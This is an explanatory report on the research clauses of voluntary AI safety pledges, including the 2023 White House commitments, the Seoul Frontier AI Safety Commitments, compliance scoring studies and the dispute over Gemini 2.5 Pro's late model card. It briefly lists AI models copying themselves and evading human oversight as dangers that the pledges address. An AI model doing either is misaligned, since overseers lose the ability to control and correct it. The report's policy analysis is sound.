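# Ongoing Risk-Research Commitments in Voluntary AI Safety Pledges

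## What a promise to do risk research consists of

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise, not required by statute, about how a company will develop or release AI. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made such promises to governments, to one another and to the public. Many are promises to take specific measures, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. A risk-research commitment is a looser promise to keep studying the harms AI systems may cause and how to prevent them, with no set end date. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for example, companies commit to "advancing ongoing research in AI safety", and they intend the pledge to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.

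A signatory is a company that formally puts its name to a pledge, not one that only attends the summit or helps with the draft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often have nobody monitoring them. A company can sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or do all of it in a way that no outsider can verify. They also describe the advantages of voluntary measures, which let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and keep one approach across countries whose laws differ.

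### Frontier models and the parties to the research

Most of these pledges concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Each pledge defines its scope differently, and small differences in wording matter. The White House text of July 2023 covered generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Wang and colleagues record that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the promise. Under the July wording, a company that trailed its rivals could release one new model after another without any of them being covered, whereas the September wording covered each advance on the company's own best model.

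Other definitions also measure a model against its contemporaries. The pledge companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 covers models and systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in the policy archive AGORA). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, sets the cutoff at a year behind the state of the art on general benchmarks. Its definition includes whole systems, meaning a model together with the software and tools around it.

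Legislators have tended to prefer a fixed threshold for compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order on AI and 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 also uses 10^26, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a comparison with rivals, but it doesn't change as models improve, and compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Under a relative definition, the models that a company has promised to study change with every important release in the industry, including releases by its competitors.

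The research takes several forms. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can find weaknesses before release. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some pledges treat societal risks separately from catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Societal risks are harms to groups or institutions, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

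Developers do much of this work themselves. Universities also do a good deal, as do non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tests how far AI models can act on their own. Governments have set up institutes for this work too, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Anyone outside the developer who tests its models or checks its safeguards is an external evaluator. Because the developer holds the unreleased models, the computers and the internal records, outsiders can study a model before its public release only if the developer agrees or a law requires it to.

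### Inputs, activities, outputs and access

A research promise may concern the resources a company commits, the work it does, the results it publishes, or the people it gives access to. The difference matters mostly because outsiders can check some of these much more easily than others.

The inputs to risk research are money, staff and computing power. The best-known promise of inputs is in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which dedicated 20 percent of the compute the company had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A promise with a figure in it is in one respect the easiest kind to check. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on earlier work to argue that compute can be detected and quantified, and that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder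 to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and honest safety work can also make models more capable. A company can therefore reach a target partly by relabelling capabilities research as safety research.

It also matters whether the percentage applies to a developer's current compute or to its compute at the time of the pledge. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute for safety research after half a year. An amount fixed at the start would by then have fallen from 5 percent of the total to 2.5 percent. Outsiders rarely have the accounts they would need to calculate either figure. The claim that OpenAI fell short of its promise became public through insiders who spoke to Fortune (2024).

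Money that companies give to outside researchers is easier to trace than money they spend internally, because grantees can confirm that they received it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. The total does not show how much each company gave, because philanthropists also contributed.

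Activities are things a company promises to do, usually each time a certain event occurs. Signatories of the White House pledge promised to red-team all major public releases of new models within its scope. A release has a public date, so anyone can ask whether testing came before it. The testers' effort is much less visible, and the promise doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Involving an outsider doesn't settle what an adequate test is either. Under the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, each is to work with an external auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories have no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both keep that promise with tests of very different severity.

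Outputs are published results, such as the reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests that the White House signatories promised for each significant new model. These promises are the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether a report exists and can count research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers from a group of companies and universities from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for joint papers among institutions. The companies published the equivalent of 255 papers on safety and reliability, about 20 percent of their 1,272 papers on generative AI. The universities published the equivalent of 438 out of 3,140, about 14 percent. Such a count gives trivial and important papers the same weight and misses a company's unpublished findings, so a falling count may mean that a company is doing less research or only that it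 is publishing less.

Access means letting outsiders study the model. At the British government's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access promises are easier to check than the others because someone outside the company knows whether the access was given. That person may not speak up, though, since an evaluator who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to be discreet.

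Access also comes in degrees. The most limited kind is using a finished product over the internet. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) interprets the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring considerably more of its signatories. On that reading, they should give external evaluators the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations for monitoring after release, along with its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning the model writes out before it answers). A promise of "access" that doesn't specify the degree can mean almost anything between these two.

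Pledges mix the categories, often within one sentence. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, organisations commit to "conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety, security and trustworthiness. This commitment includes both an activity and an input but doesn't specify an amount for either.

### Continuing duties and one-off duties

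The Seoul pledge contains both types of duty. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it applies when it finds them. Signatories also promised to "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risks. On the day the French summit opened, anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. The promise to invest has no deadline, and a company cannot complete it however much it has already invested.

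The research also has to change over time. A test for dangerous capabilities that suited the models of 2023 may reveal little about a later model that writes software and operates other computer systems by itself. The pledges allow for this. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". A company that kept to its original research plan for years would probably do worse work than one that discarded it. But the same freedom lets a company drop a line of research because it is expensive.

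A slow decline in safety research is hard to call a breach. Suppose a company has fifty people on safety research in the year it signs, forty-five a year later and forty the year after that, while the rest of its staff doubles. It has still invested in safety research every year. No single departure broke the promise, and the company can say, perhaps truthfully, that forty people with better tools now do more than fifty did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a decline. Rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, so competition pushes companies to weaken their commitments. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements, and a company whose customers care about safety may also have an incentive to keep its commitments.

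Changes to the wording of a promise raise the same difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers had made their frameworks less specific or weaker without clear justification, but cautioned that a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice. Without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has adapted its promise or backed away from it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that developers' own accounts of the changes missed 64 percent of the material ones on a strict standard and 30 percent on a lenient one.

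A continuing duty to do risk research can still have value. A pledge can leave the research topics open but require specific evidence, such as a yearly statement of how many people worked on safety, how much compute they used and what they published. People could then see a decline, even if they still disagreed about whether it breached the pledge.

### Five questions for every case

Pledges differ so much in form that a comparison needs the same questions each time.

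1. What does the company owe? Some pledges name an amount or an occasion, others only a subject. Wang and colleagues had two people score 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from the White House pledge, and the two at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, in large part because of ambiguous wording. Their clearest example of vagueness was the commitment on societal risks, which includes a general promise to advance AI safety research.

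2. Who does the research, and who pays for it? A developer's own staff see the most and have the least independence. Outside researchers may still depend on the developer for money, for access or for both.

3. How does the company show progress? Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the White House signatories did not promise to publish evidence of what they had done, so silence does not prove that a company did nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest a public report six months after signing, with the action taken on each commitment.

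4. How does the text change? A company can rewrite its own policy alone, whereas a pledge to a government has a counterpart who might object. It also matters whether readers learn what changed and why.

5. What follows a breach? Often the only consequence is bad publicity. In some places the law now attaches duties to documents that began as voluntary ones: under California's statute, as Zhu explains, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

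### The ten cases by date

- 5 July 2023: OpenAI pledges a fifth of the compute it has secured to date to alignment research.
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make the first White House commitments. Others join in September 2023 and July 2024.
- July 2023: Four developers found the Frontier Model Forum, which later supports outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. Other developers follow with their own.
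- 30 October 2023: The G7 governments issue their code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A pledge by Chinese companies comes later and belongs to the same case.
- November 2023: Four developers agree at Bletchley to testing before deployment, and joint work with government institutes and outside evaluators grows from there.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
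- July 2025: The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears.
- September 2025: California enacts Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which joins consumer law as a possible means of enforcement.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one of several pledges that autumn.

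## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight commitments, which Wang and colleagues describe as the first major ones that leading AI companies made to governments. The full text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), is only three pages long. In brief, the companies promised to:

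1. red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security;
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and without which nobody can run it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks;
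6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of each significant new model;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first and seventh commitments contain promises to do risk research.

### The two research clauses

Most of the first commitment concerns testing. Companies promise a detailed red-teaming programme for every major release within the pledge's scope, with significant attention to listed dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The text also describes safety and capability evaluations as "an open area of scientific inquiry", an admission that nobody yet knew how to do them well, and companies commit to advancing this research. A company that ran the tests available in 2023 but never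 tried to improve them would therefore meet only the testing part of the commitment.

Another sentence commits the companies to safety research more broadly and names two subjects. Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does, and robustness against misuse means that a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. Outsiders can at least look for papers on these subjects. However, the text does not specify how much research is required, so a company with a large laboratory and one that publishes a single interpretability paper a year could both claim to comply.

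The seventh commitment's heading, which promises to "prioritize research on societal risks", is stronger than the text below it. In that text, companies recognise the importance of avoiding bias and discrimination, and then promise "generally" to advance AI safety research, give their trust and safety teams more power, protect privacy and children, and manage AI's risks. They do not promise research on bias, the first example in the heading, or specify what research on societal risks should take priority over. The word "generally" weakens the promise further, since a company could close a particular line of research and still say that it advances safety research in general.

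Neither the first nor the seventh commitment defines "AI safety research." The term appears alongside interpretability and misuse in the first, and alongside privacy and child protection in the seventh. The White House's press fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), omits both promises of safety research, as well as the promise to study interpretability, and keeps only the promise of research on societal risks.

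### Signatories, scope and duration

In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, bringing the total to sixteen. The later signatories are a mixed group. Palantir, for instance, sells data-analysis software and, as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, does not develop frontier models.

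On the most natural reading, the research clauses committed a company to the research from the day it signed, whether or not it ever released a model within scope. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and in September the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own best model. This limit applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and the research clauses mention none, so the September change did not affect them. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the explicit focus on frontier models notable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of generative models, which is a fair reading of those on testing and reporting.

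The companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. Elsewhere in the text the White House mentions executive action and bipartisan legislation, so the drafters probably had federal rules in mind, but a company could argue that a state or European law also qualifies. It is also unclear whether a law covering some of the issues would end the whole pledge or only the matching parts. If it ended only the matching parts, the research promises could well outlast the others, because legislators often require tests and reports but seldom require a company to study interpretability.

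### After the change of administration

In its September fact sheet, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Biden then issued an executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded, but Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' promises "were not undone". By their own terms, the commitments last until regulation ends them, so they still stand unless state or European law counts as that regulation.

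The research promises have no end date, but since January 2025 no official has had the job of asking about them. In July 2023 the White House said that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but the September fact sheet omitted that line, and nobody had set up anything more formal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected within days in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement contained no method for holding the companies accountable. Davis Wright Tremaine also found no compliance mechanism, though the firm thought that consumer-protection law might apply to a company that broke its public commitments. The September fact sheet is now on an archive site, under a notice that describes it as historical material "frozen in time".

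### The first anniversary

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All except Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that companies had adopted red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but had made less progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders' reports and publishing their own reports.

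*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, the Benton Institute's summary of her article, reports that it was unclear whether the companies would have taken the same measures without the pledge. This doubt applies especially to research. OpenAI had announced its plan to put a fifth of its compute into alignment sixteen days before the White House event, so the White House can hardly take credit for it. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights.

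A second anniversary check, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, relied partly on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices. He thought that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often did so weakly. He said the language on rewards for outside reports was so loose that a scheme excluding many problems with models arguably complied. He also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded issues with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues later credited OpenAI with extending the scheme to cover such issues. If careful observers can disagree about whether a company pays for a certain type of report, which is public information, they have little hope of agreeing on whether it "advances" research.

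### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with wording taken from the pledge, and scored all 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 scores. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, model documentation and policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that each company controlled the evidence about it. For indicators about a specific model, they used the company's flagship.

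Two of the authors scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this rate of agreement substantial, but a little over half of the final scores were passes, and two people guessing at random with that split would agree about half the time. The scorers clearly read the documents in much the same way, but many of the scores required judgement.

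The average company scored 53.3 percent and the median company 50 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80 percent), Google (76.7 percent) and Microsoft (73.3 percent). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to publish something, so the authors suspect that the first group's normal business already fitted the pledge better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

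Some of the averages reflect the scoring rules more than the companies' conduct. Watermarking had the highest average, 92.2 percent, largely because companies whose models produce no audio or images received full marks by default. The average for the security of model weights is 17 percent in the abstract but 22.9 percent in the results section. The difference exactly matches the effect of giving Palantir full marks rather than none on that commitment. The appendix gives it full marks on the ground that it does not develop frontier models.

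### The scores for research

The companies scored an average of about 55 percent on the seventh commitment. Google earned all four points. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce earned three each, while Adobe, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned one each. The other six earned two each, including Anthropic, which publishes interpretability research, and Palantir, for which the scorers found no safety research. The total score is therefore a poor guide to which companies do research, and the four indicators need to be examined separately.

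| Promise | What counted as a pass | Passes out of 16 | Companies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with enough resources or authority to deal with risks | 2 | All except Google and Inflection |
| Advance AI safety research | Research, or research tools, for safeguards and safety evaluations | 12 | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Stability AI |
| Advance privacy | Work on privacy risks in what language models generate or in stored user data | 10 | Adobe, Anthropic, Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI |
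| Protect children | Partnerships or tools against child sexual exploitation | 11 | Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Scale AI |

Twelve companies passed on safety research, but the evidence was very uneven. Google earned the point by regularly publishing and funding research, and Scale AI by building a test of whether models have knowledge that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Nvidia had released a toolkit for building safer chatbots, and Cohere had a grant programme for researchers and let them stress-test its models. For OpenAI, the appendix cites the Preparedness Framework, which is a safety policy rather than research. OpenAI also had research it could have shown, but one sufficient item was enough for the point. A pass therefore shows that a company did something but not how much, since a single toolkit earns the same score as a whole research department.

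The failures show how much the scores depended on the undefined term. The scorers cited a survey of bias in language models as evidence that Adobe's researchers study fairness, but withheld the point because they decided that fairness research is not AI safety research. Yet this commitment's heading covers research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". The scorers gave Apple the same point, citing a paper on making language models produce less toxic text, which is not obviously closer to safety than Adobe's work. Each decision is defensible from the text, but a scorer who followed the heading would have passed Adobe, and I see nothing in the pledge that would prove that scorer wrong.

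The most thorough study of the pledge has no indicator for the more specific research clause, the first commitment's promise to study interpretability, robustness and better evaluations. Its three indicators for that commitment concern internal red-teaming, external red-teaming and the range of risks that the red-teaming covers.

### Who empowers a trust and safety team?

One of the four indicators covered trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. To pass, a company had to explicitly identify such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

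Google passed because its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a product launches. Inflection passed because a policy it published in 2023 authorised its safety team to block malicious users and put mitigations in place. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team and gave it a zero. Microsoft had a council for responsible AI, Meta had teams that built safety tools, and Anthropic had made safety work a company-wide goal, but none of the three received the point.

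The scorers applied their rule consistently, but a company earns credit under the rule for having a team with the right name and publicly describing that team's powers. The scores therefore don't show that Inflection did more than OpenAI or Anthropic to prevent harm. Two companies passed, so it is possible for a company to publish this kind of information.

### When silence counts as failure

A zero means that the study found too little public evidence, so the company may have done nothing or may have done the work without publicizing it. This is a serious objection to the scores because the pledge requires companies to publish only their reports on new models, which must also disclose red-teaming and safety procedures.

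Wang and colleagues accept the point but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because these were prominent public promises and the companies say they favour transparency. They add that a company can raise its own score at any time, since it decides what to publish. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to withhold some information, such as how it guards its model weights or what it shares with a government and has no right to release. They still think most companies could disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security.

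The reply is weak for security, since a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. It is much stronger for research, because researchers normally publish, and even a company that keeps its most sensitive findings private can say what subjects it works on and how many people work on them. Four zeros on safety research are therefore better evidence of inactivity than eleven zeros on model weights, though still not proof.

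The scoring also errs in the companies' favour. The study gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even when the same company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. It included evidence dating back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so work that predates the pledge could earn a point for keeping it. The study can therefore show that a company acted consistently with its pledge, but not that it did so because of the pledge.

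### What the authors would change

Their first recommendation is that a commitment should have a specific goal and state what evidence would show that the company has reached it. They question whether promises as general as those in the seventh commitment mean anything. This recommendation needs some adjustment for safety research, which is never complete. A clause could instead require a company to publish its methods for testing dangerous capabilities each year and let outsiders try to reproduce the results.

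The second recommendation is to write separate commitments for each company or for each position in the supply chain. All sixteen companies made essentially the same promises, whether they trained frontier models or built products on other companies' models. The paper cites the 2024 White House commitments on nonconsensual sexual images, which give Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms. Similarly, a company that trains its own models could commit to research on their internal workings, while one that only uses other companies' models could commit to research on the harm they do in its products.

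The third is public verification. The paper recommends regular reports in a standard form and finds that companies' voluntary disclosures are no substitute. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the scorers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The paper cites as a good example a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each, though it does not treat this self-assessment as proof of compliance. The paper also recommends that companies state what they did differently because of the pledge. For research, they would need to give a figure for staff, spending or compute from before they signed, which the 2023 commitments did not require.

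## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Ten months after the first White House commitments, the British and South Korean governments secured a similar pledge from a more international group. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already joined the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) from China.

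The pledge has three intended outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, they are accountable for doing so, and they are transparent about it to outsiders. Eight numbered clauses fill in the detail, and the first four form a procedure:

1. Assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without safeguards.
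3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

The safety framework that each company promised to publish is the document in which it sets all this out.

The companies promised to follow a procedure whose methods still needed a good deal of research. A threshold for help with biological weapons, for example, is useful only if someone can measure how much help a model gives and how far the safeguards reduce it, and both are difficult to measure. Governments had not settled where the thresholds should lie either. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They named two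 capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

### The two research promises

The first research promise is in the preamble, where the companies affirm eight "current best practices". These are much shorter versions of the eight White House commitments, in the same order. The seventh is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems". The White House heading gave bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples, but the Seoul preamble gives none. The promise covers only frontier AI, so research on discrimination by an older or simpler system, such as a program that sorts job applications, would not count. The Seoul clause on public transparency applies only to the numbered clauses, not the preamble, so a company doesn't have to report its research on societal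 risks.

The second promise is in clause V. Companies will "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement commitments i-iv", which include identifying risks, defining thresholds and judging whether safeguards work. They will also contribute to the science of these subjects and take account of it. This research promise is more useful than the one in the preamble because it gives the research a purpose, which is to make companies better at carrying out the other commitments.

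However, in the text that AGORA reproduces, clause V sets no minimum investment and doesn't require companies to state what they were spending when they signed. A company could therefore halve its research budget and still say that it continually invests. Clause VI adds that companies will assign "sufficient resources", but each company decides what is sufficient.

In clause VII, the companies promise public transparency about how they implement the first six clauses, including the clause on investment, but the commitments set no reporting date. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is disproportionate to the benefit of publishing it. Many companies would probably withhold research budgets and staff numbers as commercially sensitive. They should still share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

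A company's thresholds also affect how much research it has committed to do. If its framework has no threshold for loss of human control, clause V gives it little reason to study safeguards against that danger. Clause V also covers identifying risks, which narrows this gap somewhat, since a company that works seriously on finding new risks should notice when its framework leaves one out.

Companies may alter their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to reaching the three outcomes if they publish an update with their reasons. Read literally, this covers the promise to invest in clause V as well as the details of a framework. A company could replace that promise, explain why, and say that it was still managing its risks effectively. Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul text has no clause about when it ends, and it names nobody to receive complaints.

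### The Paris deadline

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. On 7 February, the week before the summit, the British government added the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

METR keeps a public list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its March and December 2025 copies show which companies had published soon after the deadline and which published later.

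| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework listed by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft in March, full framework by December | xAI |
| Nothing in March, framework by December | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

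IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, which may or may not count, depending on how strictly one reads the promise of a framework "focused on severe risks". METR does not endorse the documents it lists, so being in the first row means only that a framework existed.

Every signatory promised a framework, and the text makes no exception for companies behind the leaders. METR has written an example framework for developers that have not yet reached the frontier. Some of the six companies in the last row may have thought they had no frontier model to manage, and the clauses about models do apply only to frontier models. 01.AI and MiniMax have a better excuse because they signed only days before the deadline, but they still had nothing on the list ten months later.

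The twenty signatories have published twelve frameworks, a fair result for a pledge without penalties, though not all of them resulted from it. Anthropic had published its own eight months before Seoul. The companies that started from nothing had help from *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson that summarised current thinking on how to write one. Nobody has been able to draw up a comparable list for clause V, because there is no document whose absence would show that a company had stopped investing.

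### The AI Safety Index

The most recent check on the signatories is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. One indicator records whether a company signed the Seoul pledge and published its framework. The table combines this indicator with three of the grades.

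| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for existential safety | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Published | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published | C | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | Published | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not published | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not published | D- | F | D- |
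| xAI | Yes | Published | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | Not published | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | Not published | F | F | F |

Nearly sixteen months after the Paris summit, Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework. Z.ai received the same grade for safety frameworks as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed the pledge. The institute attributes both ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and its chief executive signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, yet the company had not produced a framework, the one document with a deadline. Mistral did not answer the survey. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The Seoul text has no exemption for open models, so this complaint doesn't explain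 Mistral's missing framework, though it may be fair about some of the grades.

The Index also rates Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. These ratings are weak evidence because Anthropic's comes from its own answer to the survey, and xAI did not return the survey this time. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims independently and often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice.

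Two of the 37 indicators deal directly with research. One covers the safety research a company publishes, and the other covers its support for outside researchers through funding, mentoring or access to models. Both belong to the existential safety area, which also includes a company's strategy for extreme risks and its monitoring of models in internal use. The reviewers chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute publishes only the average grade for the area. Anthropic's D+ therefore doesn't show that it does little research, since the reviewers may have marked down its strategy.

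The finding on xAI is more relevant to clause V. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there, and it is hard to see how a company without one could continually invest in assessing risks. If the finding is right, it is the closest thing to a documented breach of the clause. But it is based on a lack of public evidence, and xAI could answer it by describing its safety staff and their work.

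The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain dangers. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Under the Seoul text, a company that can't keep the risk below its threshold must not develop or deploy the model, whatever its rivals do. The companies could reply that the rule on changes lets them revise their approach if they explain why. They would have an arguable case if the rule is read literally, but that reading would leave the fourth clause with very little effect.

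Axios cautioned that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those views matter more for the grades than for the factual findings. METR's list also has no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, so a less concerned panel would have found the same gap.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models by "meaningful margins", but published no details of its safety tests. Within days, Google made the model available to hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model, when the model went into production. On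 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics believed the missing model card broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. According to TIME, Google updated it on 28 April with a 17-page document that described specific evaluations and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The update mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

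On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said the UK institute had received the model only after its public release.

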